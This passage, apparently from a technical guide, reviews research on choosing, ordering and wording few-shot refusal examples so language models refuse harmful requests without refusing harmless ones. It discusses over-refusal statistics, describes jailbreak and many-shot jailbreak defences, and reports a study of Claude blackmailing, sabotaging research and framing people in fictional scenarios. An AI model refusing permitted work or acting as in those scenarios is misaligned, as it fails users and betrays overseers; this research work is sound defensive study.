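Llama 2 separated safe prompts from unsafe ones well, rather than just becoming more reluctant overall. If it had refused requests at random, it would have had to refuse about 83% of them to cut harmful replies from 21% to 3.5%. But the two kinds were easy to tell apart, because the safe prompts were mostly requests such as explaining photosynthesis or listing ways to manage time, while the unsafe ones included requests for bombs and password crackers.

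The lock example shows why ordinary answers can remove so many needless refusals without teaching the boundary. An answer about the garden gate rules out "always refuse" but not "refuse if there is an alarming word". The same is true of answers about health tips and cubes. Varshney and colleagues included no examples near the boundary and did not test the model on safe prompts near it, so a model that had learned a surface cue could have done just as well in their experiment.

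### Mixtures of refusals and answers in medical models

Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2026), in *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations*, used harmful and harmless examples on the same topic for models that answer questions about medical images. One example is a refusal to explain how to exaggerate the pain from a brain scan for personal gain, and another is an answer to a question about which findings in a scan might indicate a tumour. Language models wrote the questions, so the method needed no doctors. The researchers tested the models on 660 images, each with harmful and harmless questions, and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained words such as "sorry" or "illegal".

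With refusals alone, LLaVA-Med v1 gave these results:

| Refusals in the prompt | Harmful questions answered | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.6% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 17.9% | 30.6% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 22.8% |
| 8 | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| 16 | 32.6% | 6.3% |

Adding more refusal demonstrations reduced over-refusal, as Xue and colleagues conclude, but from four demonstrations onwards the model also answered more harmful questions. The gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless questions was 52 percentage points with two demonstrations, 64 with four, 66 with eight and 61 with sixteen. After the first four, extra demonstrations mostly made the model less cautious overall. In the newer LLaVA-Med v1.5, which is built on a different language model, two demonstrations cut harmful answers only from 61.5% to 44.8% and raised needless refusals only from 3.0% to 4.4%, and adding more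 made little difference.

Ordinary answers alone did no harm and may have helped slightly. With sixteen ordinary answers and no refusals as examples, v1 answered 60.8% of harmful questions, down from 72.6% without examples. It refused no more harmless questions than it did without examples. This agrees with Dai and Patel's finding that ordinary helpful exchanges made two of their four models less likely to comply with harmful requests.

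Xue and colleagues then fixed the total at four examples and varied the share of refusals from none to all. Keeping the number of examples constant makes this a cleaner comparison than adding answers to a fixed set of refusals. They plotted the results against a line for a random filter, which rejects every question with the same probability and so amounts to a pure caution shift. More refusals generally meant fewer harmful answers and more needless refusals, but the trade-off was better than the random filter's.

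The order of the examples had a large effect. When the refusals came first and the answers last, the models refused the fewest harmless questions but answered nearly as many harmful ones as they did without examples. When the refusals came last, the models answered the fewest harmful questions but refused the most harmless ones. Random order gave results in between. Xue and colleagues suggest that interleaving helps a model learn to treat the two kinds of question differently. A simpler explanation is that the models partly copied the kind of reply they had seen most recently. Reordering the same examples does not change which rules fit them, so a model that had learned the boundary between harmful and harmless questions should not be so sensitive to order.

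The examples share a topic but are not matched pairs. Words such as "exaggerate", "fake" and "fraud" could separate most of the harmful questions from the harmless ones. Xue and colleagues' harmless examples were ordinary clinical questions rather than near misses, such as a doctor asking how to tell when a patient is exaggerating pain.

### When the system prompt already asks for safety

Developers usually add examples to a system prompt that already contains instructions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, tested two such prompts. The role-based prompt begins by telling the model that it is a safe, helpful and harmless assistant, while the task-based prompt begins by saying that its task is to give helpful, accurate and safe replies. To each they added either three answers to ordinary questions,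 such as what the capital of France is, or three refusals, such as declining to help hack an account. They measured how often replies to jailbreaks were safe.

In the reported experiments, examples strengthened role-based prompts by up to 4.3 percentage points (4.5 according to the abstract) and weakened task-based prompts by up to 21.2 points. The largest drop was on Qwen-7B-Chat, whose rate of safe replies fell from 96.5% to 75.3% when the examples were ordinary answers. Refusal examples lowered the same model's rate by 13.6 points.

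On average, examples gave role-based prompts little or no benefit. The paper reports an average gain of 2.0 points from ordinary answers, but its results match that figure only if the two models that got worse are excluded. Over all five models, ordinary answers produced an average gain of 0.1 points, and refusals an average loss of 0.9. Most of the difference comes from a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before it replies, which lost 13.2 points with refusals. Averaged over four test sets, examples lowered scores with both prompts, by about 0.6 and 0.9 points for the role-based one and 3.0 and 4.0 points for the task-based one. The results varied widely around those averages.

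More cautiously, the results suggest that examples hurt the task-based prompt more than the role-based one. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples reinforce a role but draw attention away from a task instruction. But they did not measure attention, and they tried only one wording of each prompt. Both prompts also tell the model to refuse harmful requests, so the role-based one does more than describe a role.

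The drop with task-based prompts seems to conflict with the results of Varshney and colleagues, whose instruction also described a task but worked better with examples on all three models. However, Varshney and colleagues mixed refusals with answers and used plain harmful requests, while Wang and colleagues used one kind of example at a time and disguised the requests. Nobody has varied these factors in one experiment, so developers should test their examples together with their actual system prompt.

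Wang and colleagues also used XSTest, but they wrapped its prompts in jailbreaks and reported refusal rates for safe and unsafe prompts combined. They did not break down over-refusal by type of example, so a safety gain from their refusal examples could still be a caution shift.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments compares near misses with an equal number of ordinary harmless examples. Varshney and colleagues show that two ordinary answers can prevent most needless refusals of everyday requests. It is still unknown whether two answered near misses would do more for people like the shed owner.

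*Mitigating Exaggerated Safety in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a few examples of good replies removed 90% of Llama 2's needless refusals on XSTest and improved Phi-3's results by 97%. Those figures cover only the safe prompts, so they don't show whether the models also answered more unsafe ones, and they don't compare different kinds of harmless examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) makes that comparison, but for fine-tuning. It reports that harmless training data built around the cues in harmful requests led to far fewer needless refusals than ordinary instructions did.

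The experiment for prompts would compare versions that contain the same two refusals but different pairs of answers. In one version the answers would be to ordinary requests, like the one about the garden gate, and in another they would be to near misses, like the ones about the shed and burglars' habits. The test requests would need to include new near misses, plain requests and harmful requests without alarming words.

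If models learn by eliminating possible rules, near misses should reduce refusals of requests like the shed owner's more than ordinary answers do. If examples only shift a model between a cautious and a permissive mode, near misses might also make it more willing to help burglars. If near misses and ordinary answers have the same effect, that would suggest the model responds mainly to how often the assistant helps.

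A second comparison would replace one refusal with another that contains no alarming word, such as the one about the neighbour's back door. In the eight-rule example, only that kind of refusal excludes the last rule that permits evasion. These studies drew their refusals from lists of openly harmful requests, and none tested whether refusals of less obviously harmful requests work better.

Both comparisons also need to be run on stronger models. Apart from GPT-4 in Wei and colleagues' tests, these prompt experiments used small open models. Leading models now refuse almost none of XSTest's safe prompts even without examples, so an experiment on them would need harder requests or a policy that differs from their defaults.

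## Choosing the number, order and source of the examples

Until someone runs those comparisons, developers have to borrow methods for choosing examples from other tasks, mostly text classification. Researchers usually start with a large pool of labeled examples and pick a few for the prompt, often a different few for each new request. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) calls this choice the most critical influence on how well in-context learning works. But the usual methods are designed to improve average accuracy, and some of them make it harder to teach a boundary.

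### What each method looks for

The standard method, which Jiachang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022, is to show the model the examples that most resemble the new request. An encoder, a separate model that turns text into a list of numbers, represents the request x as φ(x) and each candidate example c as φ(c). Each candidate's score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, cos(φ(c), φ(x)), and the k highest-scoring candidates go into the prompt. The score does not depend on the candidates' labels or on what the model would do without the examples.

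Because this method ranks candidates one at a time, it may choose four that all convey the same thing. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a remedy from 2023, by Gupta and colleagues, which is to score whole sets. A coverage score adds up, over the parts t of the request, the best match that any example in the set S provides:

coverage(S) = Σₜ max similarity(t, c), taking the maximum over the examples c in S.

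Diversity methods penalize similar examples. One version scores a set by the determinant of its table of similarities, which for two examples with similarity s is 1 − s². Two unrelated examples score 1 and two identical ones score 0. This rule works badly for matched pairs, because a pair with a similarity of 0.95 would score less than 0.1. A developer who wants variety should keep each pair together and choose pairs that differ from one another.

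Gao, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models*, also considered which labels the model confuses. They started with the new text's nearest neighbours and found the two labels that the model rated most likely for that text. The first filter kept neighbours whose correct label was one of those two, the second kept only those that the model had also misclassified, and the third kept only those that it had misclassified as the other of the two labels. On three tasks with 4 to 28 labels, applying one, two and three filters raised the average F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, by 1.5, 2.2 and 2.6 points over nearest neighbours alone.

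With only two labels, "refuse" and "answer", both are always in the top two, so the only filter that still removes anything is the one for misclassified examples. For refusals, the method therefore amounts to showing the nearest requests that the model gets wrong.

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Misconfidence-based Demonstration Selection for LLM In-Context Learning*, left out similarity and ranked examples by how confidently the model gets them wrong. Their misconfidence score for an example is

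ψ = (highest probability of any wrong label) / (probability of the correct label).

If the model would refuse the shed owner with probability 0.9, that example scores 0.9/0.1, or nine. The method starts with 16 random examples, scores the rest of the pool with those 16 in the prompt, and then replaces eight of the 16 with the highest-scoring examples. Across 13 tasks with a version of GPT-3.5, it averaged an F1 score of 75.4, compared with 69.9 for nearest neighbours and 67.4 for random examples.

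When Xu and Zhang picked all 16 examples by misconfidence, accuracy fell by 5 to 12 points on four of the five groups of tasks, which they blame on losing the balance of labels. When they measured the model's mistakes with no examples in the prompt, accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points. So when choosing refusals, it is better to look for mistakes with the current examples in the prompt, and to keep both labels well represented when adding new ones. A confident "mistake" can also be a labelling error in the pool, so someone should recheck the label before using the example.

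### Similarity in recent comparisons

Those results come from models that are now obsolete. More recently, *Meta-Sel* (Wang and Jia, 2026) compared 12 selection methods on five open models, which had to sort users' requests into 54 to 150 intents, such as reporting a lost card. Choosing examples similar to the request usually worked well. On a banking dataset with 77 intents, Qwen3-8B scored 60.6% with five random examples and 90.1% with Wang and Jia's own method, which relies almost entirely on shared words.

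On another dataset, though, the largest model scored 91.6% with random examples and 84.6% with their method. Wang and Jia attribute this to the dataset's many requests with similar wording but different labels, such as "set a reminder" and "set a timer". Matched pairs also have similar wording but different labels.

Choosing examples by similarity also helps less when there are only two labels. Five random examples include both "refuse" and "answer" about 94% of the time if the two labels are equally common, but they include the right one of 77 equally common intents only about 6% of the time.

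Choosing examples by similarity can still help in content moderation. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) had small open models sort posts and search results into illicit promotion and harmless text. Similar examples worked better than random ones, especially when the prompt had eight or fewer, and the gap narrowed at 32 or more. However, an illicit advert usually has to hint at what it sells, so wording is probably a better guide there than in cases where harm depends on permission.

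The newest comparison, *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026), concerns robots. Choosing demonstrations by similarity did no better than choosing at random over 19 tasks (a difference of 0.1 percentage points), while choosing them by their measured effect on success did 10.8 points better than similarity. Controlling a robot arm has little in common with refusing harmful requests, but the method of trying an example and measuring what changes carries over to any task.

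### When every neighbour is a refusal

The lock assistant shows how similarity can go wrong. Suppose its pool contains the original five refusals and two answered requests, and the shed owner asks, "How do I break into my own shed after losing the key?" As a crude measure of similarity, we can count the different words that each stored request shares with this one:

| Stored request | Reply | Shared words |
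|---|---|---|
| How do I break into a house while the owners are on holiday? | Refuse | 6 |
| How do I break into an office to steal a laptop? | Refuse | 5 |
| How can I pick the lock on my neighbour's garage? | Refuse | 4 |
| How do I force a window to rob a flat? | Refuse | 3 |
| How do burglars choose which houses to rob? | Answer | 2 |
| Which lock should I fit to a garden gate? | Answer | 1 |
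| What is the best way for a burglar to get past an alarm? | Refuse | 1 |

The four nearest neighbours are all refusals. Ignoring common words, as Wang and Jia's method does, doesn't help, because the only shared word left is "break", and both stored requests that contain it are paired with refusals. An encoder that captures meaning would rank the pool somewhat differently, but would still tend to place a question about breaking into a shed near questions about breaking into houses.

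The shed owner's prompt would therefore contain four examples that fit all eight rules from the earlier calculation, including "always refuse". All four would be labelled as refusals. *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning* (2023) found that uneven labels had little effect. *Beyond Performance* (2024) reports that they noticeably bias a model only in extreme cases, when one label has a single example or none. Nearest-neighbour selection produces this extreme case for the users whom the near misses should protect. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) offers a possible mechanism for the bias, in which each further copy of a label adds to the total attention that the label receives.

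Conversely, if a burglar asks politely about a neighbour's back door, the retrieved examples may all be questions with helpful answers, such as the one about feeding the cat. When the user's wording determines which examples appear, an attacker has some control over them.

Searching the refusals and the answers separately, and taking the nearest few from each, gives a better balance of labels. *Class-RAG* (2024), a moderation system, uses two unsafe and two safe reference examples in its prompt this way. For the shed owner, though, the two nearest answers in the pool above are about burglars' habits and garden gates, and neither contains a request for a way in. The rule "refuse any request for instructions" therefore still fits all four examples.

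The pool therefore also needs near misses. Suppose the developer adds a matched pair from the earlier set, the refused request "How do I break into my neighbour's house while she is away?" and its answered twin, "How do I break into my house while my neighbour is away with the key?" The twin shares eight words with the shed owner's request, more than any refused request does. A search for two examples from each side now returns two refused break-in requests and two answered requests, this twin and the question about burglars' habits. Only two of the eight rules fit all four examples, the intended one and the one that also requires an alarming word before refusing. Under either rule, the model would answer the shed owner. Neither search can rule out the second rule until the pool contains a refused request without alarming words.

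A developer with a dozen good examples can avoid the problem by putting all of them in every prompt. Retrieval becomes worthwhile when the policy has too many parts for that.

### How few refusals are enough

A model needs very few examples to resist a known jailbreak. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, built a store of 50,000 harmful requests with refusals. Their system retrieves the entries nearest to each incoming request and adds them to the prompt. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, the developer adds a batch of examples of it with refusals to the store, without retraining the model.

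In a pilot with three small open models, four refusals that matched the jailbreak cut its average success rate to below 10%. In the full system, the first two examples gave nearly all of the benefit. Averaged over two types of jailbreak, success fell from 55.9% with no examples to 18.5% with two, 17.6% with three and 16.2% with four. Against the jailbreak that was harder to block, a fixed set of refusals lowered success from 53.4% to 40.8%, while refusals retrieved for their relevance lowered it to 20.4%. For both types, the search found examples of the jailbreak almost every time once the store held 8 to 16 of them.

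But this store contains only refusals, so every example retrieved for the shed owner's request would be a refusal, however good the encoder was. Chen and colleagues checked for side effects with programming problems, school mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and scores changed little on average. Like Wei and colleagues' harmlessness tests, these contain few requests near a policy's boundary, so a store like this still needs testing on harmless requests that sound harmful.

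### Storing both sides of the boundary

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a store designed to avoid this problem. A moderation filter uses it to check each request before the main model answers. Each entry describes one way of disguising harmful requests and has separate lists of conditions for blocking a request and for permitting a similar but harmless one. The filter retrieves several entries, discards any that don't apply and then decides whether to block the request.

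After the filter has judged a harmful request and its harmless counterpart, a language model compares the outcome with the entries already in the store. It may add an entry, revise or delete one, or leave the store unchanged. For example, if the filter blocked the harmless request, a revision would broaden the conditions for permitting requests.

Choi and colleagues tested the system on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and AgentHarm, which covers tasks for models that use tools. They disguised the requests in six ways and averaged the results across the disguised and original versions. Without paired updates, refusal of harmless requests rose from 3.5% to 15.3% on HarmBench and from 6.3% to 26.2% on AgentHarm. The filter also let through slightly more harmful requests without them, so the pairs had made it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than just more permissive.

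A second experiment, on a later version, added the parts one at a time. Each cell gives the share of harmful requests let through, then the share of harmless ones refused:

| What the filter has | HarmBench | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|
| No store | 52.8% / 4.3% | 36.2% / 14.3% |
| Past requests with verdicts | 42.4% / 1.9% | 30.3% / 12.7% |
| Written entries, blocking side only | 15.5% / 13.7% | 18.7% / 27.3% |
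| Permitting conditions added | 13.7% / 12.2% | 20.8% / 29.3% |
| Paired updates added | 13.2% / 3.7% | 22.3% / 13.2% |
| Relevance check added | 11.2% / 3.9% | 21.7% / 14.0% |

Plain stored examples reduced both kinds of error, but stopped far fewer harmful requests than the written entries did. Over-refusal rose sharply when the store held general conditions for blocking without limits. Allowing exceptions barely helped until the paired updates supplied harmless requests to base them on. A developer who writes a rule such as "refuse requests about forcing entry" into a prompt should expect the same over-refusal, and draw the exceptions from actual harmless cases.

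The first seven or eight pairs of examples produced most of the gain. Choi and colleagues use an F1 score that combines the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless ones allowed. On HarmBench, the score rose by 20 points with the first seven pairs and by 32.6 with all 80. On AgentHarm, it rose by 7.3 points with the first eight pairs and by 10.7 in total.

The harmless counterparts for HarmBench were easy, however. Human raters gave them an average of 1.23 on a five-point scale of how harmful they looked. The store also reduced refusals on harder prompts by other researchers, from 16.0% to 9.1% for XSTest's safe prompts and from 56.9% to 33.5% for OR-Bench-Hard's. The filter blocked about 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts with or without the store.

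On AgentHarm, the filter still admitted between 42.8% and 53.2% of harmful tasks under the three most effective disguises, which rely on persuasion or repeated rewording. Learning from live traffic reduced this but also made the filter refuse more harmless tasks. In one test, the share of harmful tasks admitted fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, while refusal of harmless tasks rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. Refusal of harmless requests rose in 11 of the 12 live tests, so the filter can become more cautious even when its store learns from pairs.

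### Order and placement

The order of the examples also affects a model's reply. Wu and colleagues grouped their examples by label and found that the label nearest the new text had the most influence. The model wrongly flagged many more harmless texts when the illicit examples came last, and fewer when the harmless ones did, though it then risked missing illicit texts. The medical models in Xue and colleagues' tests also tended to be influenced most by whichever came last, refusals or answers.

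The effect of order shrinks as the set grows. When Wu and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the same examples, the standard deviation of the F1 score was 3.1 points with four examples, 4.8 with eight, 1.5 with 16 and 0.6 with 64. A developer comparing two sets of six examples could easily mistake a lucky order for a better set. Testing each set in several orders guards against this. For the final prompt, a mixed order without a regular pattern is the safest default, because strict alternation can become a cue.

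*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* describes SafeEnd, a defence that uses recency to counter attackers who fill the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The developer adds a single fixed refusal after the user's request, just before the model replies. With 32 of the attacker's examples in the prompt, the attack succeeded 63.5% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B without the added refusal. The success rate fell to 58.0% with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it among the attacker's examples, and 4.2% with it at the end.

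Over-refusal hardly changed. On XSTest, Llama's rate went from 9.0% to 9.2% and Qwen2.5 7B's from 19.3% to 19.7%. On OKTest, another set of harmless prompts, Llama's rate went from 8.0% to 8.4% and Qwen's from 1.6% to 3.2%. This is surprising because Wu and colleagues and Xue and colleagues found that ending on the harmful side produced more false alarms. One refusal may not be enough to cause false alarms on ordinary requests, but nobody has tested the two arrangements together.

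According to the paper, SafeEnd works because the final refusal moves the model's internal representation of the request back to where it was before the attack. That can't be quite right, because these models process text from left to right, so later text cannot change how they represented an earlier request and can influence only the reply. Recency is a simpler explanation, and it suggests using SafeEnd to counter large numbers of bad examples rather than to teach a boundary.

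People who write examples also have habits in how they order them. Under the theory of teaching sets, a teacher should choose examples right at the boundary, while under a curriculum approach, easy cases should come first. In *How Do Humans Teach* (2011), Khan, Zhu and Mutlu asked people to teach a robot a concept defined by a simple threshold. One of the three strategies they observed was to start from the extremes and work inwards. They showed that this makes sense for a teacher who wants to minimise the learner's expected error after each example.

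A language model processes the whole prompt before it replies, so it doesn't matter how wrong it would be after only the second example. People's habit of teaching with extreme cases first may still explain why so many sets of refusals begin with bombs and burglary. A developer who starts that way should also include examples up to the boundary between harmful and harmless requests.

### Adding pairs until they stop helping

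Peng, Ding and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Demonstration Selection Strategies in In-Context Learning* that the best examples depend on the model as well as the task. A developer therefore has to test how a particular model responds to a particular set of examples, and can use the results to build the set.

The developer starts with a small set of examples from both sides of the boundary, such as the six lock requests built from one break-in question. The developer also writes matched pairs to measure progress and keeps them out of the prompt. These pairs should cover each type of request in the earlier calculation, with several wordings of each. Testing the model on them before adding any examples to the prompt shows which mistakes it already makes.

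With the six examples in place, the mistakes that remain indicate which rival rule the model is following:

| Mistakes on new requests | Likely rule | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the shed owner and the question about burglars' habits, answers the back-door question | Refuse alarming words | A refusal without alarming words and an answer with them |
| Refuses only questions like the one about burglars' habits | Refuse anything about entry without permission | A refusal and a twin that doesn't ask for instructions |
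| Refuses only owners like the one with the shed | Refuse all instructions for getting in | A refusal and a twin with permission |
| Answers only the back-door question | Refuse only if there is also an alarming word | A refusal without alarming words and a twin with permission |
| Refuses more of everything, including the garden gate | None: a caution shift | Answers to ordinary requests |

Real models rarely follow one rule exactly, so the developer should compare rates over perhaps ten requests of each type. If none of these rules fits, the wrong replies may share another feature, such as length or the mention of another person, which the developer should then rule out too.

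The developer then adds the pair that contradicts the most damaging rival and reruns the held-out requests. Adding a refusal and an answer together keeps the labels balanced, whereas Xu and Zhang's method could unbalance them. The new pair should use a different setting from the held-out requests, or the test will show only that the model can copy the examples.

Suppose the lock assistant now answers the shed owner but still helps with the back door. The next pair could show it refusing someone who wants to get into an ex-partner's flat after the locks were changed, and answering someone whose landlord changed the locks and left a new key with a neighbour. If the assistant then makes fewer back-door mistakes, the pair is worth keeping. If two or three pairs make no difference, the model probably has a strong tendency that examples alone won't overcome, and stating the rule in words or fine-tuning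 is more promising than adding another pair.

The developer can stop adding pairs when new ones no longer improve the share of held-out pairs that the model gets entirely right. Order alone can change this share a lot, so a reasonable rule is to stop after two additions in a row that each gain less than the spread between different orders of the same set. Xu and Zhang found that repeating their replacement step sometimes made results worse, so the developer should keep the best version so far, even if it isn't the latest.

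Published results suggest when adding examples stops helping much. Wang and Jia's accuracy on the banking task rose from 90.1% with three examples to 92.3% with five, 92.5% with ten and 92.9% with 20. Most of Wu and colleagues' models stopped improving between 16 and 32 random examples. With carefully chosen examples, performance could level off sooner, though a policy with several grounds for refusal will need pairs for each.

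Before settling on the set, the developer can test it with each pair removed in turn and drop any pair whose absence doesn't change the results. The final score should then come from new pairs, because the held-out pairs will have influenced too many of the developer's choices.

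## Writing the answers that the examples show

So far, the answers in the lock examples have been little more than the labels "refuse" and "answer". In a real prompt, the developer has to write out the full answers, and their wording affects which harmless requests the model later refuses.

### One pair, four kinds of answer

Take the matched pair "How do I break into my neighbour's house while she is away?" and "How do I break into my house while my neighbour is away with the key?" A developer could answer the two requests in these ways:

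| Form | Request | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | Neighbour's house | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." |
| Refusal with its reason | Neighbour's house | "I can't help with that, because she hasn't agreed to let you in." |
| Partial answer | Neighbour's house | "I can't explain how to get in without her agreement. If you left something inside, I can help you write her a message." |
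| Helpful answer with its reason | Own house | "As it's your own house, check for an open window, then call a locksmith. You may have to prove that you live there." |

A stock refusal gives the model only the label, which for the break-in request excluded none of the eight rules in the earlier example. If the refusal also gives the reason "she hasn't agreed", and the model treats that as a condition of the policy, the four rules that don't depend on permission are ruled out. If the reason also mentions instructions for getting in, only two rules remain. If the model treats the reason as complete, a single demonstration teaches the intended rule.

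A careless reason for refusing can also mislead a model. "I can't help with that, because burglary is illegal" suits the refusal, but a model could apply the same reason to the question about how burglars choose houses, which the policy allows. The reason should state the policy's condition for refusing rather than the topic.

In the helpful answer, the phrase "as it's your own house" states the difference that changed the label. Without it, a model might link the change to the missing key instead.

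### Refusals that never say no

Whether models use reasons in this way is a question for experiments, and Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, ran the most direct one. They think of a request x as carrying two signals:

φ(x) = φ_sem(x) + φ_surf(x).

The first is the request's meaning, and the second is its surface pattern of words. Kim and Kim use the formula to reason about the problem and don't claim that a network stores the two separately. In the safety dataset they used, 1,922 of 2,163 replies opened with a refusal and then explained it. They suspected that training ties this formulaic opening to the words that harmful requests have in common, so that a harmless request with the same words also triggers it.

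To test this, they took 256 harmful requests from the dataset and had a language model rewrite the refusals in several forms, keeping the requests the same and the explanations as close as possible to the originals. They mixed each version with the same 1,024 ordinary instructions and answers, then fine-tuned four base models, which had previously learned only to predict text. The table shows the share of XSTest's safe prompts that each model then answered properly:

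| Form of the refusals | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 48% | 56% | 50% | 31% |
| Refusal, then reason | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Reason, then refusal | 60% | 60% | 54% | 61% |
| Reason only | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 66% | 69% | 60% | 60% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 83% | 72% | 72% |

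A model trained on reasons alone never explicitly refuses. When asked how to blow up a house, one such model replied that this was illegal and dangerous and suggested professional help for problems with the home. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it gave instructions, while the model trained on refusals followed by reasons apologised and warned about harm.

Adding a reason after a stock refusal did not help on three of the four models. Moving the refusal to the end helped, although the content was nearly the same. A model writes its reply from left to right, so one that has learned to open with "I'm sorry" is already refusing before it writes the reason. This agrees with the earlier finding that an apology at the start of a reply made OLMo refuse both safe and unsafe prompts.

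Training on reasons alone made the models only slightly less safe. On AdvBench, no version complied with more than 6% of the harmful requests. On a second set, MaliciousInstruct, Llama and Mistral each complied with 6% after training on reasons alone, compared with 2% and 0% after training on refusals followed by reasons. But when GPT-5.1 judged the replies instead, the two forms never differed by more than three percentage points, and neither was consistently safer. On four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, Llama's average compliance was 20% with reasons alone and 21% with refusals and reasons, and Mistral's was 15% and 16%. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct consist mainly of direct harmful requests, so they don't show how these models would handle the polite question about the neighbour's back door.

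Length doesn't explain the benefit. Reasons cut to their first sentence were about as long as the stock refusals (98 characters on average, against 89), yet models trained on these shortened reasons still answered many more harmless prompts than models trained on the stock refusals.

Uniform wording causes part of the trouble. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, Llama answered only 44% of XSTest's safe prompts, down from 71%. Rotating 15 differently worded refusals raised the share answered from 39% to 55%. So even a friendly phrase does damage if it opens every refusal and no other answers, and varied refusals still do some damage.

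Kim and Kim also attached the refusal only to training requests that contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" requests that Llama answered fell from 88% to 72%, and most other requests were unaffected. This is good evidence that a model can learn to refuse in response to a surface cue, though weaker than the paper suggests. Each rate comes from 50 requests, and for "kill" the drop was only three requests. The share of harmless requests about money that were answered fell from 60% to 42% even when the refusals were attached to a different word.

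The pattern also held without fine-tuning, when Kim and Kim added two safety demonstrations to a prompt that already had three examples. Llama answered 81% of XSTest's safe prompts when the demonstrations gave only reasons, 58% when they gave stock refusals and 52% when they gave both. Mistral answered 72%, 52% and 49%. Compliance on MaliciousInstruct stayed at or below 6%.

These were base models with very little training in following instructions, and even the best version failed to answer between 17% and 28% of the safe prompts, many more than today's leading models. The harmless training examples were ordinary instructions rather than near misses. Once a set contains answered near misses, the form of the refusals may matter less, but changing it takes no extra work. A product that needs an explicit refusal can put it after the reason and vary the wording, as in "Your neighbour hasn't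 agreed to let you in, so I can't help with this."

Kim and Kim did not include partial answers among the forms they compared, but their scoring shows a risk in using them. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, one model apologised for having no physical abilities and then gave tips. A lenient judge counted such replies as help and gave one model a score of 81% on the safe prompts. A stricter judge gave it 71%, and human readers gave it 74%. If demonstrations pair partial answers with harmless requests, a model could learn this hedging. Partial answers belong with requests that have a harmful part and a harmless one, such as a request that asks both how to open an ex-partner's door and how to change the lock on one's own.

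### Why a reason can carry a behaviour further

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the model's own conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional workplace scenarios. They fine-tuned it on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant always behaved well, but misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new replies using extra system prompt instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethics and values more often, and removed those instructions before training. The assistant behaved equally well in both sets of transcripts, but training on the second set reduced misconduct to about 3%.

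A smaller dataset, in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas, worked as well and seemed to carry over better to other situations. Its replies were rewritten in a final step to fit Anthropic's principles, and without that step misconduct was 19%. The rewrite may have improved more than the reasons, because Kutasov and colleagues did not hold everything else fixed as Kim and Kim tried to.

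de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, looked for the same effect in a simpler task. They trained a small model to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box, then asked it about other subjects. After training on examples alone, it boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training reply also began with a sentence saying that the assistant always boxes its final answer, the figure was 94.5%. But a sentence with no bearing on boxes, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", still produced 62.5%. Other filler sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation.

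In both the filler and "Thank you for asking!" experiments, a fixed sentence made the trained behaviour spread to prompts unlike the ones in training. This is useful when the aim is to box every answer, but not when the behaviour is refusing. Repeating one reason word for word in every refusal might therefore act much like a stock refusal. Kim and Kim's finding that reasons work better when they name the requested act is consistent with this.

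The content of the reasons also seems to matter. In another test, de la Fuente and Conmy trained two models on the same practical recommendations, which took animal suffering into account. One model's training data gave that suffering as the reason, and the other's gave ordinary practical reasons. The first model expressed more concern for animals on new prompts and still answered coding questions normally. In the lock example, giving "a locksmith would do less damage" as the reason might produce the right refusal without teaching the model anything about permission.

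### Stating the rule in words

A developer can also state the rule directly: "Refuse to explain how to get into a property if the person getting in has no permission. Answer everything else about locks and burglary." This rule applies to boats, safes in hotel rooms and other cases that no example covers, provided the model understands the words. Si and colleagues' experiments showed that an instruction can also shift a model towards a feature it would otherwise ignore.

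OpenAI built a moderation model, gpt-oss-safeguard, around this idea. The model takes the written policy along with each text, so a developer can change the policy without retraining. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with conventional classifiers, which are never given the policy and have to infer it from thousands of labeled texts. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. The model also makes mistakes when applying written policies. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* found that when the larger version had to apply several policies at once, it got every label right on only 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general model it came from.

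In practice, these policies contain examples too. *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a template from LM Studio, which worked with OpenAI on the release, has definitions, a list of violations, a list of acceptable content and two examples of each. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a tutorial that draws on OpenAI's guide, recommends four to six short, labeled borderline examples and a policy length of 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It also warns against qualifiers such as "generally".

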